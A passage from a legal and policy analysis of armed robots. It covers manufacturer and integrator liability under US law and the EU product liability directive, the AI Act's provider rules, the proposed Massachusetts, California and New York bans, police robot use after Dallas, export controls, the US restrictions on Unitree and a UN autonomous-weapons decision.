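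If the US Army approved detailed drawings for a rifle mount on a Vision 60, and Ghost Robotics followed them and disclosed the known risks, the company would have a good defence against a claim about the mount. A maker whose robot the Marines bought online would have more difficulty using this defence, because the government probably never approved the robot's design. The maker could still use ordinary defences, such as arguing that someone substantially modified the robot after the sale.

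In April 2026, the US Supreme Court refused to extend the defence to a contractor that had allegedly disobeyed the military. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* describes the case of Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded in 2016 by a suicide bomber at a US base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a contractor, Fluor, which Hencely accused of negligence. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that contractors ordinarily have such a defence only when the lawsuit is about "precisely" what the government requested. So a company that loaded a robot's rifle in camp against orders could not escape a lawsuit just because it was working in a war zone.

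### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must put its rules into national law by the same date. A robot placed on the market before then stays under the 1985 directive, even if it injures somebody years later. The original wording was "after" 9 December, which would have left products marketed on that day under neither directive, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this.

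Under the new directive, the cyclist must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a defect and a third party's act both contributed to her injury, the manufacturer is liable for the full amount. The warehouse owner's decision to fire would therefore not reduce what the manufacturer owes, but the manufacturer is liable only if its robot was defective.

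A defect will be difficult to show under the European Union's directive. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. In the recitals, which explain the directive, the European Union includes some foreseeable misuse, such as an operator's lapse of concentration, but describes foreseeable use as resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Arming a robot may be predictable by now, but in much of Europe a private person could hardly do it lawfully. So an unarmed robot that works properly probably isn't defective merely because somebody can mount a rifle on it.

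The integrator is in a weaker legal position than the original maker because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into commercial service, becomes a manufacturer of the modified product. If the rifle goes off when the robot slips, the integrator would probably be liable without proof of carelessness. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the robot that its changes hadn't affected, such as a leg motor. The cyclist could then claim against the original maker. A hobbyist who armed a robot only for private use would probably not be liable as a manufacturer, but ordinary negligence rules would still apply.

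The definition of a substantial modification may give manufacturers a reason to leave weapons out of their risk assessments. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a change of purpose counts only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. If the manufacturer had listed gun-mounting as a risk, an integrator that armed the robot might therefore argue that it had not substantially modified it. The possibility of this argument would be a bad reason to write a worse risk assessment, and the argument might not help the integrator anyway, since it built a new product and sold it under its own name.

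Under the directive, a manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. But it can still be liable if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed to maintain safety. The recitals give cybersecurity as the main example. If an intruder took over an armed robot through a flaw in the maker's software, the cyclist would have a much better claim than she has for a rifle with a separate trigger.

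Under one part of the definition, a maker has control if it can supply software updates. Taken literally, this would cover most modern robots, and an integrator could claim that it never acted outside the maker's control. A court would probably ask whether the maker had authorised the particular modification. The recitals support that approach, because under them a maker does not consent to another device being connected merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. Offering an open software kit should therefore not make the maker responsible for every gun that someone connects to the robot.

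Resellers can also be liable. A reseller that imports a robot from outside the EU is liable for its defects alongside the foreign maker, so the cyclist does not have to pursue a company in China. A reseller that bought the robot from another European firm is generally liable only if it fails to identify that supplier, or another responsible company in the EU, within a month of her request. A ban on weapons in the maker's terms of sale may help the maker recover money from a customer, but no contract can take away the cyclist's rights under the directive.

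### Who becomes the provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act can affect a lawsuit over an injury, even though it doesn't itself entitle the injured person to damages. Under the liability directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.

Most duties for high-risk AI fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. Article 25 transfers that role to anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. If the integrator turned a robot's system for following luggage carriers into a high-risk system for identifying intruders by their faces, the integrator would become its provider. The original provider would have to cooperate and share technical information, unless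 it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

Not every armed robot would count as high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes some kinds of biometric identification and police work, but no general category for weapons. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk. A remotely aimed rifle on a quadruped might fall into neither group, so Article 25 might not transfer any high-risk duties to the integrator.

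These duties also start later than planned. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, gives the delays as 16 and 12 months, respectively. A robot's AI could fall under either date, depending on why it counts as high-risk.

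The AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion would no longer apply if a private security firm used such a system, and it covers police work only when that work is exclusively for national security. The liability directive has no military exclusion, so someone injured by a defective army robot might have a claim against its manufacturer even where the AI Act does not apply.

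### What the maker knew and could have stopped

If the maker had seen news reports about other armed robots, the cyclist could more easily show that the danger was foreseeable. But after *Smith & Wesson*, knowing that some buyers misuse a product isn't enough to make the maker liable for aiding and abetting. A warning about this integrator would be much stronger evidence against the maker. If a customer had sent the maker a photograph of the integrator's last armed robot, and the maker had then supplied the integrator directly with another robot, a jury could well find the maker negligent.

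In Europe, the maker's knowledge matters less because the directive doesn't require fault. The cyclist could still use evidence of that knowledge in a separate negligence claim under national law. She might also obtain the maker's internal reports, since a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once she shows that her claim is plausible.

If the maker could have disabled the robot remotely, its liability would depend partly on whether it had a duty to do so. American courts don't generally require a company to recall a product unless the government has ordered it to, and the plaintiffs in *Twitter* could not identify any duty to cut off customers who used a service for crime. However, the Supreme Court accepted that such a duty might exist in other situations. The argument for a duty would be strongest if the maker had confirmed that a particular robot carried a rifle, had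 a contractual right to disable it and did nothing for a month. The ability to disable the robot would matter little if the maker learned about the rifle only after the shooting.

A European claimant could argue that the maker should have sent an update to block the weapon. For a rifle with its own trigger, this argument would probably fail, because an update that stopped the robot's legs would not stop the gun. According to its recitals, the directive also creates no general obligation to supply updates. If the maker had offered a safety update and the warehouse owner had refused to install it, the maker would normally not be liable for the missing update.

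Suppose finally that the integrator had fine-tuned an open-weight model to spot intruders, and the model aimed the rifle at the cyclist because it misclassified her bicycle as a weapon. The directive covers software, including hosted AI models, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that published a model for free would usually fall under this exclusion. A company that gave away a model to help sell its chips would be less certain to qualify, and a licence that banned certain uses might also disqualify the model as open-source.

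Even a commercial model developer could avoid liability by proving that the mistake probably came from the fine-tuning. If the original model already confused bicycles with rifles, the developer and the integrator might both be liable. The integrator cannot avoid liability by saying that the model was free, because it chose to build the model into a product and sell it.

American law is less settled on whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let some product liability claims over a 14-year-old's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, to the extent that they concerned the design of its app. The cyclist could rely on that decision, but it was an early ruling in a different kind of case. The model developer would also have a strong component-parts defence if it did not help build the armed robot.

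### Could a safeguard make the maker more liable?

A maker's lawyer might advise against adding a weapon detector because it would create evidence that could be used against the maker. If the detector flagged the integrator's robot in March, an employee dismissed the alarm, and the robot shot the cyclist in June, the cyclist would have a much better case than if there had been no detector. A maker that promises to monitor its robots may also acquire a duty to do so carefully, especially if other people rely on the promise.

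A new lock can also be evidence that an older robot could have been safer. In American federal courts, a plaintiff cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove fault, though courts may admit it for other purposes. This rule doesn't cover improvements made before the injury, so one made in April could be used against the maker of an older robot that injured someone in June. The EU directive gives makers more protection, since a better product or update doesn't by itself make the previous version defective.

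But safeguards can also reduce a maker's liability by preventing injuries and providing evidence of reasonable care. If an integrator has to break a lock to arm a robot, the maker also has a stronger argument that the integrator substantially modified the robot. The moulding-machine maker in *Robinson* benefited in this way from having fitted a gate.

A physical or software lock that sends no reports therefore carries fairly little legal risk for the maker. A detector is riskier if nobody has the time or authority to act on its alarms. Remote shutdown probably increases the maker's liability risk in the United States the most, because a plaintiff can point to something specific the maker could have done. It adds less risk in Europe, where the directive already treats a maker that can update its robots as having some continuing control over them.

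Liability may still be too small to justify expensive safeguards. If an injury led to $1 million in damages once every ten years and the maker paid 10 percent, its average cost would be $10,000 a year, compared with $1.8 million for screening every buyer. The maker might worry more about a single verdict for the full amount or the publicity from a shooting.

Lawmakers could at least make sure that companies don't face more liability because they take precautions. In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory posts, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded the next year with a law that protects services when they remove objectionable material in good faith. A similar rule for robots could protect a maker whose detector missed a gun, while leaving it liable if its staff confirmed that a robot was armed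 and did nothing.

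## Bans on armed robots and controls on trade

People can usually sue over an armed robot only after it injures someone, but a criminal ban could apply as soon as someone fits the weapon. Massachusetts bill H.5444, formally *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts House of Representatives, 2026), has advanced furthest among the American state bills still pending. The bill would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon".

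### What the Massachusetts bill would forbid

The bill defines a "robotic device" as one that can move or fly and that operates at a distance from its operator, either on command or in response to sensor data. This covers quadrupeds, humanoids and drones. It might also cover the hobbyist's motorised rifle, which could turn but not travel, though a court would have to decide how far from its operator a device must be.

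The bill defines a "weapon" as any device designed to threaten a person or to cause death, incapacitation or physical injury. Its examples include firearms, chemical irritants and explosives. Because the definition depends on what the device was designed for, it doesn't cover a kitchen robot holding a bread knife. The company selling a robot dog with a flamethrower could argue that it designed the flamethrower to burn weeds. Similar bills in California and New York list flamethrowers, which would make that argument harder.

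The word "knowingly" protects people like a courier who delivers a sealed crate without knowing the robot inside has a gun. It would probably not protect someone who knew about the gun but had never heard of the law.

Anyone convicted would spend at least 18 months in custody, with no probation or suspended sentence. The maximum is five years for a first offence and 15 for a fourth. Massachusetts already sets the same penalties for unlawfully carrying a gun. These penalties seem reasonable for someone who sends a robot carrying a rifle down a street, but a judge would have to give the same minimum sentence to a student who taped pepper spray to a toy robot for a video. The state attorney general could grant waivers for education and entertainment, but the student would have to apply beforehand, as would an art group like MSCHF if a paintball gun counts as a weapon.

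The bill would also make it an offence to use any robot, armed or not, to threaten to commit a crime or to criminally harass or physically restrain someone. This goes further than the 2022 industry pledge, which covers only weapons.

### Whom the bill would reach

The hypothetical cyclist shot by a warehouse owner's robot would have good claims under this bill. The integrator made and sold an armed robot, and the warehouse owner possessed and operated it, so both would have committed a crime even before the shooting. The bill lets individuals sue over violations and recover their lawyers' fees if they win.

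The wording of the offence would not cover the maker or the reseller, because the robot they sold had no weapon on it. This would be true even if the maker knew exactly what the integrator was planning. A prosecutor would have to rely on the general law against helping someone commit a crime, which normally requires proof that the helper shared the criminal's intent. A developer whose model helped to aim the rifle would probably avoid liability for the same reason.

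The bill doesn't require makers to screen buyers, record serial numbers or install locks. But it would let the attorney general grant waivers for developing and testing technology that detects or prevents weaponization. A maker would need a waiver because testing a weapon detector properly may require mounting a real gun on a robot.

The bill could also help makers enforce their own rules. Boston Dynamics can cancel an order if the buyer's intended use is illegal, and the bill would make most plans to arm a robot illegal in Massachusetts. A criminal law also applies to people who buy robots secondhand, who ordinarily aren't bound by the maker's contract.

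The ban would not apply to the US Defense Department, the Massachusetts National Guard, or companies working under a Defense Department contract. A company arming robots for an allied army would need a waiver. Most of the documented cases involve American or foreign armed forces, so the bill would mainly affect private individuals like the inventor Alexander Atamanov.

The House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, the Athol Daily News reported. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) still listed it with the Senate's Ways and Means committee on 2 September, and no Senate vote appears to have followed. Formal sessions were due to end on 31 July. Healy's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026) reports that new rules allow later ones for bills in conference committees, where the two chambers settle their differences. A bill must pass the Senate before it reaches that stage.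 The Senate could still approve H.5444 in an informal session, where a single objection can usually block a bill. Otherwise it will expire when a new legislature takes office in January 2027. In *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, the law firm Mintz suggested that legislators could instead add the proposal to a larger economic development bill.

### Police robots after Dallas

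In July 2016, Dallas police killed a barricaded gunman, who had killed five officers, by sending a bomb disposal robot to him with an explosive attached and detonating it. Negotiations had failed, and the police chief said that other options "would have exposed our officers to grave danger", according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Weapons* (2024). *Governing* reports that a grand jury later found the killing justified. Some years later, the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida described it as the country's only use of deadly force by robot.

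Police are usually justified in killing someone only because that person is an immediate danger to others. Sending a robot removes some of that danger, because it can wait outside a door for hours and nobody dies if the suspect shoots it. This makes it harder to justify using the robot to kill the suspect, even though doing so spares officers from walking into gunfire. The objection is weaker if the suspect can still hurt people elsewhere, and the Dallas gunman reportedly claimed to have planted bombs.

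Critics also worry that police who are allowed to use armed robots in the worst emergencies will also use them in more ordinary ones. In late 2022, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that would have let police use robots to kill, then reversed the decision within days after a public backlash. In Oakland, police dropped a proposal for robots armed with shotguns. Police in both cities wanted the option, though this does not show that armed police robots will become common.

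H.5444 would let state and local police use armed robots to dispose of bombs, and to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Police could use a robot to blow open a door, for example, but it would be illegal to use one to kill a suspect, as Dallas police did in 2016.

The Massachusetts bill would also ban some less violent police tactics. In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he ran out, they drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down. The bill counts tear gas as a weapon, and its ban on restraining people with robots applies to officers too. Police could still use a robot to take a gun away from a suspect, as officers in Los Angeles County did in 2016 with a robot that had a claw.

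The bill's rules for police have two weaknesses that the Senate could fix. The training exemption refers to the wrong clause numbers, so read literally, it leaves out bomb disposal training. The warrant requirement covers only robots carrying a weapon or a disrupter, although some reports present it as a limit on drone surveillance. Police would need a warrant for an unarmed camera drone only where existing law already required one.

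### Two failed bills in California

Boston Dynamics sponsored a similar bill in California, AB 2681. AGORA's *California AB 2681 (Weapons Robotic Devices 2024)* (2024) lists a fine of $100 to $2,000 for a violation. The committee's analysis put state surcharges at about 310 percent of the fine, for a maximum total of roughly $8,200. The penalty was mild, but prosecutors would not have had to prove knowledge, because the final version dropped the word "knowingly" from an earlier draft.

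Both chambers passed the bill with no votes against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024 because police sometimes use robots to deliver "less-lethal force" against armed, barricaded suspects (Newsom, 2024). Akilah Weber, who wrote the bill, said the last-minute opposition had "blindsided" her, according to DroneXL's *California Governor Vetoes Ban on Armed Police Drones* (2024). ACLU California Action (2024) accused Newsom of putting the police lobby and weapons manufacturers ahead of residents' safety.

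Newsom had a point, since sending a robot with tear gas may be safer for everyone than sending an officer with a gun. But this was a reason to widen the police exemption, not to leave private people free to arm robots. Because a governor can't rewrite a bill, his veto also blocked the limits on private people, which he supported.

Weber, by then a state senator named Weber Pierson, tried again in 2025 with SB 93. The amended text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) exempted all federal, state and local government staff acting within their jobs. It prohibited only operating an armed robot, so an integrator could have built and sold one legally. The Daily Journal's *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police* (2025) reported that the ACLU and other critics attacked the police exemption at an April hearing. The committee still approved the bill 6–0. The Senate's appropriations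 committee held it back in May, and it died in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB93* (2025). The ACLU's criticism may not have been the reason, because that committee is concerned mainly with cost.

| Measure | What it prohibits | Penalty | Exception for police | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Making, selling, possessing or operating an armed robot or drone | At least 18 months in custody | Bomb disposal; destroying property in an emergency | Passed the House; no known Senate vote |
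| California AB 2681 | The same, except possession | Fine of $100 to $2,000 | Much the same | Governor's veto, 2024 |
| California SB 93 | Operating an armed robot or drone | Fine of $100 to $2,000 | All government work | Died in 2026 |
| New York A399 and S3133 | Making, selling, equipping or operating an armed robot or drone | $25,000 to $100,000 | Bomb disposal; destroying property in an emergency | In committee when last listed |
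| Federal drone law, 2018 | Operating an armed drone | Up to $25,000 per violation | Aviation regulator can authorise use | In force |

Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reports the New York penalties. A separate New York bill, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3049* (2025), would ban police from using armed robots. It would also ban them from using robots for surveillance, defined as any observation of civilians, so police could not send an unarmed Spot to look for a hostage. A New York City Council proposal from April 2026 is narrower, covering armed robots and uses that are substantially likely to injure someone (intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871*).

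The federal law is the only measure in the table that is in force, and it applies only to aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) explains that flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached is illegal without the agency's specific permission. A gun mounted on a robot dog instead of a drone would fall outside this rule, though ordinary gun laws would still apply.

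Guariglia's claim that no American laws protect people from armed police robots is a little too strong. California police need approval from local elected officials before acquiring weaponized vehicles, and San Francisco's policy forbids using robots for deadly force. But these are local decisions that officials can reverse, and San Francisco's supervisors changed their minds within days.

### The bills' supporters and the objections

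Boston Dynamics told The Robot Report that it had helped develop the original Massachusetts bill, and the ACLU of Massachusetts praised that version's sponsors. In July 2025, Boston Dynamics testified for the Senate version alongside MassRobotics and a drone industry association. The company's lawyer, Kelly Peterson, said the industry did not want consumers to weaponize its devices, as Wessling (2025) reported in *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*.

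Boston Dynamics seems sincere in supporting these bills, since its own terms already forbid weapons. It also has little to lose, because the bills would punish customers who misuse its robots and protect its reputation, while requiring almost nothing of a company that sells unarmed robots. A bill requiring every maker to record its buyers would be a harder test of the industry's support.

One objection is that existing law already covers the worst cases. When Representative Michael Day introduced H.5444 on the House floor, he mentioned two drone plots: a Tennessee man was arrested while preparing to bomb an energy substation, and an Arizona teenager was sentenced for planning to attack a pride parade. Police caught both without a law on armed robots. A ban would add the most to existing law when someone legally owns both the gun and the robot and has not threatened anyone. Police could then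 act before a shooting, but they might also arrest people who would never have hurt anyone.

The California committee had narrower concerns about an early draft. The draft exempted only companies that already had a Defense Department contract, which would have excluded companies seeking their first. It might also have outlawed BattleBots, a competition in which remote-controlled machines fight with blades and flamethrowers. The final version exempted both new contract seekers and robot competitions, provided that the competition robots carried no firearms. Massachusetts would leave such cases to waivers, which are more flexible but give the attorney general a great deal of discretion.

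A defendant could also invoke the constitutional right to bear arms, though no court appears to have decided whether it covers a gun on a robot. In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), the US Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that stun guns were unprotected because they did not exist when the right was adopted, so Massachusetts could not defeat this defense just by arguing that armed robots are new.

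EFF wants a stricter ban than H.5444, one that would prohibit police from using drones or robots to inflict any bodily harm, including with pepper spray. It is also concerned about Campus Guardian Angel, a company planning pilot programmes in Georgia and Florida schools with drones that crash into attackers or shoot irritants at them. EFF argues that a gunman firing at a small drone could hit people fleeing behind it. H.5444 would probably keep drones that shoot irritants out of Massachusetts schools, because its waiver for educational purposes covers teaching, not guarding a school.

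### Export licences

Unlike these bans, export rules can apply to the maker of an unarmed robot. Governments require licences for some dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. An inspection robot may need no licence for most destinations, but stricter rules apply if the exporter knows the buyer is an army or works for one. In the European Union, for example, if an exporter knows that a product outside the control list is for military use in a country under an arms embargo, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether a licence is needed.

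American export rules don't let companies avoid such duties by choosing not to investigate. An exporter must look into warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's business. North University of China gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of its Unitree purchase. An American maker that received a foreign order with that stated purpose could not safely ignore it.

But Unitree's sale to that university was within China, so it was not an export. American rules also do not normally cover a robot shipped from China to Russia, unless it contains enough controlled American parts or technology. From 29 December 2026, China will require licences to export certain legged-robot items, and this requirement could cover such a shipment. Its effect will depend on which robots need a licence and which buyers the Chinese government wants to refuse.

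China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, AsiaOne reported. However, the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so it would not stop an integrator from using a robot model that anyone can download.

### American restrictions on Unitree

In June 2026 the Pentagon listed Unitree as a Chinese military company, saying that it contributes to China's defence industry. Martina reports that the listing limits how the US military can use Unitree's technology in future but is not a sanction. A law passed in 2023 generally bars the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies from June 2026, and from buying their finished products through other sellers from June 2027. Private Americans can still buy a Unitree Go2, and the listing doesn't forbid anyone to arm one. But it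 may prevent a repeat of the Marines' rocket launcher test, which used a Unitree robot.

In July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, banned imports of future models of foreign-made humanoid and quadruped robots. People can keep using the robots they already own. As Martina describes it, the ban is not limited to China, so it would seem to cover new quadrupeds from the Swiss company ANYbotics, which signed the 2022 pledge. The ban does not affect American-made robot dogs, including any that their makers want to fit with rifles.

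The FCC justified the ban mainly on grounds of security and industrial leadership. An FCC spokesperson told Martina that it was protecting Americans from foreign threats and helping the country lead in new technology. Boston Dynamics had recently argued in Congress that low Chinese prices would drive American companies out of the market. China's embassy accused the United States of distorting the market, and China has threatened to retaliate.

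One bill in Congress would let the FCC block Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds, and another would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese ground robots. Both were still in committee in July, according to the legislative newsletter SESSION_.

The backdoor found in a Unitree robot makes spying a legitimate concern, but preventing spying can make it harder to prevent weaponization. A government that banned all remote access to stop a foreign company from looking through a robot's cameras would also stop the company from disabling the robot if somebody armed it.

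The import ban might still reduce weaponization as a side effect. If cheap robots like the Go2 gradually disappear from American shops, fewer private individuals will be able to afford a robot to arm. But existing models would remain available secondhand for years, and honest buyers such as schools would lose the cheap robots too. The ban also gives Unitree less reason to develop a weapon lock for American customers, since it could not sell them a new model that had one.

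### The United Nations decision

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, with two years to produce a text. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. Rules on autonomy might not cover a robot dog whose operator chooses the target and fires by remote control. Most of the armed quadrupeds in the documented cases apparently work this way.
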